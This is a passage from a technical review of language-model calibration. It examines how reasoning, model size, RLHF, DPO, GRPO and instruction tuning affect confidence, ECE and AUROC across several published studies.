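Base models were no longer calibrated on either mathematics set when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. They became underconfident, and the calibration error of the three Qwen3 base models above rose to between 0.20 and 0.23 on OpenMathInstruct. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

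The vote causes the underconfidence. Suppose a model answers every problem correctly in 30 of 50 attempts, and its wrong answers are spread over many different numbers. The right answer always wins the vote, so accuracy is 100%, but semantic confidence is only 60%. That 60% is an accurate forecast of how often a single response would be right, but it is too low as a forecast of how often the vote is right.

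In this example, shifting probability towards responses that end in the model's most common answer would greatly reduce its loss, because it would make correct solutions more likely on every problem. The possible reduction is many times larger than in the 70% example. According to the theory, the model doesn't make this shift because it can't predict which answer will be most common before it has worked through the problem.

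*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion about base models' excess uncertainty in long texts. It proves that one could correct this without increasing the loss, given a tool that predicts from the beginning of a text how uncertain the rest will be. The procedure adjusts each token's probability according to where that token is likely to lead, so calibration again depends on looking ahead.

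Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the look-ahead condition directly. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and sampled each model's answers to GSM8K problems in all three styles. For each model, they then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen network, to produce the same final answers immediately. The adapter only had to imitate the model, so right and wrong answers counted equally. The original model tended to be badly calibrated where the adapter imitated it poorly.

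Most of the poorly imitated cases among these 15 data points used chain-of-thought, so the correlation largely reflects that reasoning is both hard to foresee and associated with miscalibration. The 0.5B model answering in full sentences is a more informative case. It was not reasoning, yet the add-on imitated it poorly and the model's calibration error was high. The probe identified this exception, which a simple division into direct answers and reasoning would have missed.

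Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They found that agreement among a model's final answers remained well calibrated. They present this finding as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' result, but it is also in tension with the prediction that reasoning breaks calibration.

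Differences in method may explain some of this. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model reason about each option separately and measured how often it reached the same verdict. Repeated attempts agree more easily on a verdict than on an open-ended number. Their main summary score is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A model that is right 60%, 80% and 100% of the time at confidences of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 gets a perfect correlation, even though it is badly underconfident. But they also describe the calibration plots as well aligned, so the choice of score can't be the whole explanation.

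Agreement among a post-trained model's sampled answers can be a poor sign that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Müller and colleagues also used. On average, 89% of the model's sampled answers agreed, but the majority answer was right only 48% of the time, giving an ECE of 0.41.

### No improvement with size

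Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between capability and calibration in base models that answered directly. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The theory does not include model size as a factor. A small model has learned fewer facts, but if it can predict how its answers will be distributed, it can match its confidence to its low accuracy.

The researchers used accuracy as the measure of scale because developers often do not disclose how much data and computing power they used. They plotted each model's calibration error against its accuracy on the same questions. Accuracy depends on parameter count, training data and specialization. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, comes in the same sizes as some of the general Qwen2.5 models but is built for mathematics. The plots therefore show that calibration does not track capability, which is slightly different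 from showing that adding parameters to a fixed recipe has no effect. The good results of the smallest models are more direct evidence about parameters, but they also leave little room for improvement, since a larger model can't do much better than a small one whose error is already 0.02.

The 0.5B model's failure with full-sentence answers suggests that size may still matter indirectly. The theory implies that a very small model will be less well calibrated if it has trouble predicting its own answers. This effect would appear only in the smallest models and would fade once models could predict their answers.

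For post-trained models and for base models that reasoned before answering, calibration error can appear to fall as accuracy rises simply because more accurate models have less room to be overconfident. A model that puts all its confidence in one answer has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, so overconfidence can produce an error of up to 0.6 at 40% accuracy but only 0.1 at 90%. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between accuracy and error in the overconfident cases. In the underconfident cases, the error tended to fall only as accuracy approached 100%, and they are unsure whether that pattern is robust.

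These results are in tension with the multiple-choice studies, in which larger base models were better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to how calibration was defined, since the multiple-choice studies used letter probabilities and these results are based on agreement in meaning. That can't fully explain the difference, because their theory treats multiple choice as a special case, so small models should have been calibrated there too.

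The question format may be part of the answer. If a model hasn't learned who won an obscure prize, its guesses will spread over many names, so its semantic confidence will be low without any special skill. Four lettered options prevent that spread. Müller and colleagues note that models systematically prefer certain option positions, and when a model hasn't learned the answer, such a preference would look like confidence. Correcting it requires the model to have learned how lettered questions work, which smaller models may not have done. Kadavath and colleagues' finding that solved examples lowered calibration error fits this explanation, since Nakkiran and colleagues gave every model five. The models also differ in age, since the clearest multiple-choice trends come from Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 models and from Pythia, while most of the newer study's models date from 2024 and 2025.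 No experiment has yet separated these explanations by giving the same models the same questions with and without options.

At the level of single tokens, the trend with scale also depends on the model family. The simplest correction used by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reduced loss by tiny amounts in both Qwen2.5 and Pythia. In Qwen2.5, the reduction shrank from 0.022% at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.001% at 72 billion, while in Pythia it grew from 0.018% at 14 million parameters to 0.044% at 12 billion.

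Other reported size effects are simply due to higher accuracy. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that ECE for verbalized confidence fell steadily as models grew. The median stated confidence hardly changed with size and was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. The larger models were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to a stated confidence that was too high. This can't explain the Pythia results on MMLU, where accuracy stayed near chance while the letter probabilities changed, but it is a reason to check accuracy before concluding that a larger model is better at judging its own answers.

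The null result also doesn't show whether larger models are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the models' calibration error, which doesn't measure this ability, so their result doesn't conflict with the rise in AUROC that Kadavath and colleagues found for P(True).

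## Released models before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compare the base and post-trained GPT-4 models on the same subset of MMLU. For each question, OpenAI recorded the probability the model gave to each of the options A, B, C and D. It then grouped these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after.

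A loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the change, because on average the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them.

Counting all four answer options, rather than only the chosen one, lowers an overconfident model's ECE. Suppose a model gets 86% of questions right, about what the GPT-4 base model scored on MMLU, and always gives its chosen letter a probability of 1. If only the chosen letters count, its ECE is 0.14. If all four letters count, the chosen ones make up a quarter of the data and have a gap of 0.14 between probability and accuracy. The other three have a probability of 0 but are right 4.7% of the time, so the ECE is 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.047, or 0.07. The post-trained GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 is therefore about as bad as extreme overconfidence could make it at that accuracy, although OpenAI did not publish the model's accuracy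 on the MMLU subset it used.

The plots show that post-training can badly distort a strong model's letter probabilities, but they cover one model on part of one benchmark, so they can't show how common this is. The second plot is labeled "ppo", after a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, but the comparison includes everything OpenAI did between the two models. The report also gives no AUROC, so readers can't tell whether the post-trained model became worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers still rely on these plots for general claims. For example, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites the GPT-4 report to support the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

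### A distortion that one temperature largely repaired

Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect a year earlier, in what they called a quick experiment. They tested one of their study's base models after Anthropic had trained it with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but adjusting them with a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

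A temperature T changes a set of probabilities p into new probabilities q as follows:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. In practice, the researcher divides the model's logits by T, which has the same effect as the formula. Logits are the raw scores that the model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities.

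Suppose a base model gives four options the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and is well calibrated. If training raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales them to add up to 1, the model becomes far too confident in its first choice. Dividing its logits by 2.5 brings the original values back:

| Option | Base model | After sharpening | After dividing the logits by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
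| A | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Option A has the highest probability in every column. Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so adjusting the temperature doesn't change the model's choice of letter or its accuracy. It can only correct distortions that also preserved the order. Its success here suggests that this model's training mostly sharpened its probabilities and kept the underlying information. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier tests for gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

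Changing the temperature never changes the model's answer to a question, but with more than two options it can change which questions the model is more confident about. Suppose one question gets the probabilities 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gets 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The model is more confident on the first. Sharpening both by the same power of 2.5 raises the top probabilities to 0.76 and 0.90, which makes the model more confident on the second. A change of temperature can therefore alter AUROC somewhat.

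A single temperature fails if training sharpens the model's probabilities much more on some questions than on others. If training raised the probabilities to the power 2.5 on history questions but only 1.2 on law questions, dividing all the logits by 2.5 would correct the history questions but make the model underconfident on the law questions. No temperature can help if training has moved a wrong option ahead of the right one, or if it has pushed questions on which the model used to be 50% and 90% sure to the same value near 1, because those questions can no longer be told apart. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not fix.

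### Llama 2 and the wording of the question

A comparison of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version, which was trained with RLHF, suggests that discrimination can suffer too. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both models on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled twelve answers to each question and measured how widely the answers differed in meaning. In one condition, they used the same wording of the question all twelve times. In others, they divided the twelve samples among paraphrases, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

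The paper calls its score calibration, but the score is AUROC, which measures how well disagreement among the answers predicted errors.

| Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

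When each question was asked in only one wording, the chat model's AUROC was 0.08 to 0.10 lower than the base model's. Using six wordings raised the chat model's AUROC by about half of that difference and barely raised the base model's. Cox and colleagues conclude that the base model's uncertainty about one wording already reflects its uncertainty about the question, and that post-training makes the chat model's answers depend more on the exact wording.

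Their direct measure of sensitivity to wording supports the conclusion less strongly. It is the share of variation in answers that is between wordings rather than between repeated answers to one wording. With two wordings, this share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 26% and 32% on Natural Questions. Random sampling alone would produce about 17%, so the base model was clearly sensitive to wording too. With six wordings, the two models differed by about one percentage point.

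Sharpening might explain part of the lower AUROC. If a chat model concentrates its probability on one answer, all twelve samples will often agree, and questions with full agreement can't be ranked against one another. The sampling temperature of 0.6 narrows the answers further. Different wordings would then help by restoring some variety, even if the chat model's logits still contained the missing information.

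### Six newer pairs

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the MMLU comparison with six pairs of open models. They tested each post-trained model with both the base model's plain prompt and its own chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns in a conversation. This let them separate the effect of training from that of the template.

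| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat template | Accuracy, base → chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
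| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

In all six pairs, accuracy rose but calibration got worse. On average, post-training added 0.131 to ECE and the chat template added another 0.027, so most of the increase would remain without the template.

Gemma 3 4B's final ECE of 0.421 is almost equal to its error rate of 41.9%. A model gets this ECE if it puts nearly all its probability on one letter for every question and only the chosen letter is scored. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four letters, but at this accuracy that method could not give such a model an ECE much above 0.21. The published values therefore appear to be for the chosen letter only, and comparing them directly with GPT-4's 0.074 would exaggerate the difference.

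The same models also became worse calibrated on P(True) after post-training. Each model was shown the test's answer options one at a time, rather than answers it had written itself, and asked whether each was correct. The average ECE across the six pairs rose from 0.096 for the base models to 0.288 for the post-trained models with the chat template.

### Probability collapsing onto one option

Müller and colleagues ran the widest replication of OpenAI's plots. In an experiment separate from their work on long answers, they measured letter probabilities for models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen and Google, along with a Llama and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models include base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Most have between 8 and 120 billion parameters. They tested each model on 25,316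 questions from MMLU, the harder part of a school science test called ARC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA.

To compare the models, the team wrote four prompts, each with three solved examples, and measured the total probability each model gave to the four answer letters. With the prompt they chose, instruction-tuned models gave the letters 99% of the probability, but base models gave them only 24% and often continued the text in some other way. The team therefore restricted the output to A, B, C or D and rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 1. They report that this rescaling greatly improved calibration for one Mistral base model. The chosen prompt favoured the instruction-tuned models, so it probably doesn't explain their worse results.

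Instruction tuning increased ECE in most of the model families. The plots show that this happened because many instruction-tuned models gave nearly all their probability to a single letter on almost every question. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence. A polarized model reports almost the same confidence on easy and hard questions, whereas an overconfident model might report 0.95 where it should report 0.8, and 0.8 where it should report 0.6, which still separates the easy questions from the hard ones.

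This is also why they doubt that a temperature would help. In the worked example above, option A's logit was 2.7 higher than option B's after sharpening, and dividing by 2.5 reduced the difference to 1.1. If the difference were 20, dividing by 2.5 would leave 8, and the model would still give option A a probability above 99.9%. A temperature of about 18 would reduce the difference to 1.1, but this would help only if the original differences were larger on questions that the model got right. Müller and colleagues argue that differences this large are mostly noise. However, they did not test other temperatures or judge the models by AUROC, so their claim that polarized models have lost all discriminative signal is stronger than the evidence they emphasize supports.

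The study has only five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, from three developers, and some pairs join slightly different releases, such as Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. It includes no base version of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and it excludes the Gemma 3 base model because that model gave the answer letters too little probability to measure.

Two of the five pairs are from Mistral, whose instruction-tuned models were the exception and largely escaped the collapse. The base models are probably not the reason, because the DPO version of Mistral-7B was badly calibrated. Mistral's post-training recipe is a more plausible explanation, but the company has not published enough detail to check.

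There are exceptions on other tasks too. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, had small open models sort requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. Instruction tuning had an inconsistent effect on calibration and did not always harm it. They took confidence from the probability of the category name the model wrote, which is approximate because nothing forced the model to write a valid name. Still, the result suggests that the MMLU findings may not hold for every task.

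### Two kinds of reasoning model

Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put almost all their probability on one answer letter, as the collapsed instruction-tuned models did. The reasoning version of Qwen3 and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 spread their probability more widely, and were about as well calibrated as base models or better.

Müller and colleagues link this to how the models reason. They say gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one option early, while the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models compare several and express uncertainty in writing. The second style produces longer responses. In their separate test of long answers to GPQA, the two gpt-oss models averaged about 1,800 and 2,800 tokens per response, compared with 4,300 to 6,800 for the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models.

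The split followed the developer rather than model size or architecture, which led the researchers to suspect the training recipe. Mistral's results complicate any explanation based on the developer alone, because its instruction-tuned models largely avoided the collapse while its reasoning model, Magistral, did not. Magistral's result is less certain than the others because the model often kept reasoning without end, so the team cut it off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to answer. The DeepSeek models in the study were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, so their good calibration doesn't show how reinforcement learning itself affects letter probabilities.

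Once a model has reasoned, the probability it gives a letter also has a narrower meaning, which is how likely the letter is to match that reasoning. Suppose a model works through a question ten times, concludes B in six runs and C in four, and always gives 0.99 to the letter it has just argued for. Its semantic confidence is only 0.6, and the 0.99 is a poor forecast of whether its reasoning is right. Collapsed letter probabilities are therefore compatible with Müller and colleagues' finding that agreement among repeated answers stayed well calibrated.

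### How ECE can hide a collapse

If a model gives every answer the same confidence, its ECE is the gap between that confidence and its accuracy. A model that always reports 0.99 has an ECE of 0.04 on a test where it gets 95% right and 0.49 on one where it gets 50% right, although its confidence is equally uninformative on both. Its ECE therefore measures little except how hard the questions are. This may partly explain why Müller and colleagues found much higher ECE on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU.

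A collapsed model can score better than a useful one on an easy test. Suppose a second model also gets 95 of 100 questions right. It gives 80 answers a confidence of 0.95, and all 80 are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.65, and 15 are right.

| Model, 95 of 100 answers right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for 80 answers, 0.65 for 20 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

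The second model has the higher ECE, but a user could catch all five of its mistakes by checking only its 20 low-confidence answers. The first model's confidences don't show which answers to check. For this reason, Müller and colleagues published the distribution of confidences alongside ECE. A low ECE after post-training is weak evidence that a model's confidence is still useful unless the study also reports this distribution or an AUROC.

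### Recognizing questions that have no answer

An early study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), appears to contradict these results because it found that instruction tuning improved "self-knowledge". Its dataset contains 1,032 questions that three annotators agreed were unanswerable and 2,337 similar questions with known answers. The unanswerable questions include matters without scientific consensus (such as whether alien life exists), speculation about the future, personal preferences, philosophical puzzles and calculations with missing information.

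The researchers used a text-similarity program to check whether a response resembled any of 16 phrases such as "The answer is unknown" or "It is impossible to know", rather than asking the model for a probability. They then computed an F1 score, which is high only if a model expresses uncertainty on most of the unanswerable questions and rarely on the answerable ones.

The instruction-tuned InstructGPT models scored higher than the GPT-3 models, and Alpaca and Vicuna scored higher than the LLaMA models they were trained from. Vicuna with 13 billion parameters also scored higher than LLaMA with 65 billion. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, compared with an average of 84.9% for two human volunteers.

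Some of this improvement may come from better instruction following. One of the prompts included "The answer is unknown" as an appropriate reply to an unanswerable question, and instruction tuning trains models to follow such guidance. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the largest GPT-3 model's score by 28% over the question alone and narrowed its gap with the instruction-tuned versions. The GPT-3 model could evidently recognize many of the unanswerable questions but needed examples of the expected response.

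Recognizing that nobody can answer a question is also a different ability from estimating whether one's own answer is right. A model can learn to reply cautiously to questions about alien life or the year 2050 and still assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong trivia answer. The F1 score can penalize good self-assessment, because Yin and colleagues' method counts "I don't know" as a mistake whenever the question has an answer. GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.6% of the answerable questions, and one of the InstructGPT models 10.6%, but a reply of "I don't know" to any of the others would have been counted as a mistake.

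## Training experiments that isolate the stage and the cause

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers regardless of the probability the model assigned to them. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, four possible answers to a question have chances of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 of being right. If the model samples answers in proportion to these chances, it is right 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 42% of the time. If it always gives the top answer, it is right 60% of the time. The reward for correct answers is therefore highest when the model puts all its probability on the top answer, while log loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the chances.

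### From beliefs to choices

The RLHF objective also penalizes drift from the starting model, so its optimum stops short of that extreme. For each question x, the model that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective for question x as

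$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes RLHF as "exponential tilting" of the starting model and proves that this makes better outputs more likely if the reward measures quality faithfully. DPO optimizes the same objective, so it has the same optimum.

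If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model cannot tell this question apart from others on which it has the same beliefs, then each answer's average reward is its chance of being right. With β = 0.1, the top answer's weight is 0.6 × e⁶, or about 242. The answer with probability 0.2 has a weight of 0.2 × e², or about 1.5, and the two with probability 0.1 each have a weight of 0.1 × e, or about 0.27. The top answer's probability therefore rises from 0.6 to 242/244, or about 0.99.

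The table adds an easier and a harder question, and shows what happens if one then divides the logits by 4.

| Chances of the four answers | Top answer at the optimum | After dividing the logits by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, and 0.033 for each of the others | 0.99998 | 0.87 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The three questions keep their order, and rescaling with a single temperature almost restores the original values. This may be why a single temperature largely corrected the calibration of the RLHF model that Anthropic tested in 2022. But with β = 0.01, all three top probabilities exceed 0.9999, and the differences between easy and hard questions are tiny. With no penalty, nothing in the objective keeps these probabilities apart. The formula describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach, and a learned reward model may not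 score answers by their chance of being right.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, as Lambert explains. A base model's probability for the letter B estimates how likely B is to come next. After training on rewards, that probability is how often the model will choose B. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". A helpful assistant should reply "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth. Its output probabilities would then not show how sure it is of the answer, although it would have lost no knowledge.

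By this argument, a post-trained model's output probabilities can be poorly calibrated even if the model still has information about how likely it is to be right. An experiment is needed to show that the model does retain this information. The argument also doesn't apply when a model writes "99% sure" after a wrong answer, because the model is then reporting its confidence rather than choosing among answers.

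If training rewards a model for replying correctly to the question "Is this answer correct?", the best reply is "Yes" when the chance that the answer is correct is above one half and "No" when it is below. The argument therefore implies that P(True), the probability of "Yes", should jump from near 0 to near 1 as that chance passes about 50%, with few values in between.

### Instruction tuning and RLHF on LLaMA-7B

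Zhu and colleagues varied the stages of post-training on one base model, LLaMA-7B. They fine-tuned it separately on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca from 175 seed tasks, while thousands of volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's conversations. They then measured the model's confidence, taken from its token probabilities, on the three tests they had used for Pythia: ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages, and MMLU.

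Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most. On MMLU, one pass through OpenAssistant lowered ECE below the base model's, but further passes quickly raised it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that varied data protects calibration, because OpenAssistant's responses were more evenly spread in meaning while Alpaca's formed dense clusters, but they did not test this separately. The two datasets also differ in style and subject, so we can't tell from this comparison whether synthetic text is harmful in itself.

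Extra passes over the training data often raised ECE by only about 0.001 when training updated only a LoRA adapter, but made it visibly worse with full fine-tuning.

The RLHF experiment used PPO to train the model that had already been through Alpaca three times. ECE did not rise noticeably, even after three passes of PPO. This is only weak evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration, because instruction tuning had already made the starting model badly calibrated, leaving less room for further damage. The run also used LoRA, which had protected calibration in the earlier stage.

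### Three kinds of training on Qwen3-4B

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improves calibration and reinforcement learning harms it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, DPO and GRPO for 1,600 steps each, on 35,000 examples from the training portions of their test benchmarks. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

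Four of the seven tests were classification tasks, where the team measured the probability the model gave its chosen label. The other three were GSM8K, TriviaQA with retrieved documents, and TriviaQA without them. On these, the model wrote an answer, and the team then asked it whether the answer was correct. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which is a form of P(True).

| Qwen3-4B, average over seven tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
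|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, GRPO and DPO both improved calibration on average, ending with a lower ECE than the starting model, although the paper concludes that both methods degraded the reliability of the model's confidence. Only DPO lowered AUROC, and its largest drop was on GSM8K, from 0.773 to 0.629. The rejected response in each GSM8K training pair was an empty string, so the model couldn't learn from those pairs how to tell a right solution from a wrong one.

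The starting model's developer had already trained it with GRPO, and it was badly calibrated before these experiments began. SFT therefore repaired its calibration rather than just preserving it. GRPO and DPO left most of the miscalibration uncorrected.

The TriviaQA results without documents closely match the prediction about P(True). Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table gives the average confidence in five of these groups, with the share of correct answers in brackets.

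| Group, from least to most confident | Starting model | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.234 (24%) | 0.000 (17%) | 0.228 (15%) |
| 4th | 0.977 (34%) | 0.000 (30%) | 0.312 (23%) |
| 5th | 1.000 (45%) | 0.011 (44%) | 0.457 (44%) |
| 6th | 1.000 (59%) | 0.959 (67%) | 0.644 (64%) |
| 8th | 1.000 (82%) | 1.000 (89%) | 0.860 (91%) |

After GRPO, the model's confidence switched from almost 0 to almost 1 between the groups with 44% and 67% correct answers. Before GRPO, it switched too early, at about 30%. Rewarding correct yes-or-no judgements moved the switch to where it earns the most reward but did not restore the confidence values in between. This shift also explains the fall in ECE on TriviaQA, from 0.255 to 0.191, better than accuracy does. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, but accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 54.4%.

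The same data show that probabilities can carry information even when they all look like 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the starting model's confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, but accuracy in those nine ranged from 65% in the least confident group to almost 100% in the most confident. The differences in confidence between these groups were too small to see on a calibration plot. At least for this model, this counts against the view of Müller and colleagues that polarized probabilities can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

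### Can the two studies be reconciled?

Both studies used log loss for supervised training, so the loss can't explain why the training hurt one model and helped the other, but the data can. Log loss rewards calibration on text like the training text, but Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on encyclopedia passages and exam questions. They also trained repeatedly on a small dataset, which lets a model lower its training loss by becoming more confident in responses it has already seen, without the same benefit on new questions.

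Xie and colleagues tested the model on new questions from the same benchmarks they had trained it on. Their training data also included the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong, so for the three writing tasks, SFT directly trained the model to estimate whether its answers were correct. The result shows that log loss can teach good self-assessment when the data include such labels, but not that ordinary instruction tuning, which lacks them, would do the same.

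The two studies' results on reinforcement learning disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both started from a model whose calibration had been damaged by earlier post-training, and both found that further reinforcement learning changed ECE only a little, so neither shows how reinforcement learning affects a well-calibrated model. Published models offer some evidence on that question. In the Mistral-7B lineage, for example, the version with DPO was much worse calibrated than the version with only instruction tuning.

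*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a Llama 3.1 8B lineage from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. It reports that SFT narrowed the model's range of likely answers, and that preference training then widened the gap in logits between the chosen answer and the alternatives, even when the chosen answer was wrong.

They also compared five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. When confidence was at least 0.95, the base models' answers were right 96% to 97% of the time, compared with 74% to 89% for the instruction-tuned models. The paper's headline figure, a 10- to 35-fold rise in errors made with near-certain confidence, is less reliable because two of the paper's tables disagree about Qwen3-8B, with one giving a 35-fold increase and the other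 a tenfold one.

The chat template explained part of the rise in near-certain errors. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the post-trained models the base models' plain prompt, these errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. They then tested the role of preference training directly by limiting how far DPO could widen the gap in logits. In runs on Mistral-7B with several passes through the data, the limit removed up to 35% of the near-certain errors that standard DPO produced. Unlimited growth of the gap is therefore one cause of these errors, but most of them remained with the limit in place.

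Huang and colleagues also report a severe loss of discrimination, with semantic entropy's AUROC at 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. This drop is much larger than the one found with Llama 2. But they describe repeated sampling only for the near-certain errors, and 68% of those gave the same wrong answer again. Any measure based on agreement between samples does badly on such cases, so the 0.51 may not apply to all questions.

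### How stable is confidence during fine-tuning?

The effect of supervised fine-tuning on discrimination also depends on when training stops. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested six models of up to 14 billion parameters on English–Afrikaans translation, questions about short passages, and GSM8K. It computed twelve confidence scores from token probabilities or from differences between repeated outputs, which gave 216 combinations of model, task and score.

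The study uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures discrimination because it concerns how well confidence ranks the answers, although the study calls it calibration. The ratio reflects how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the least confident ones. It is 1 if the confidence score ranks the answers perfectly by quality and 0 if using the score is no better than discarding answers at random.

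After fine-tuning, the ratio was worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the worse cases and 47 of the better ones. The ratio fell by as much as 0.290 between consecutive passes through the data. The number of training examples also affected the ratio, even when the number of training steps stayed the same.

The nearly even split between improvements and declines is probably misleading. High token probability indicates confidence, while high token entropy indicates doubt, so one of the two scores has to be reversed for a useful comparison. Neither appears to have been reversed in the published results. For the small model BART, the change on translation was +0.209 for token probability and −0.208 for token entropy. On GSM8K, the changes were −0.467 and +0.467. Scores that mirror each other in this way will produce about as many improvements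 as declines, whatever fine-tuning does.

The results for average token probability alone look less like chance and more like an effect that depends on the task. This measure became better at ranking answers in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were on GSM8K.

The study's analysis of individual answers suggests why the ranking shifts. Each additional pass through the data raised the token probabilities of about half of the outputs or slightly more, but for most models and tasks, most of those outputs did not improve in quality. Between the first pass and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident in 51% of its answers to the passage questions even though those answers got worse. Confidence was also slightly higher for answers more similar to the training data, and that similarity need not be related to whether an answer is right.

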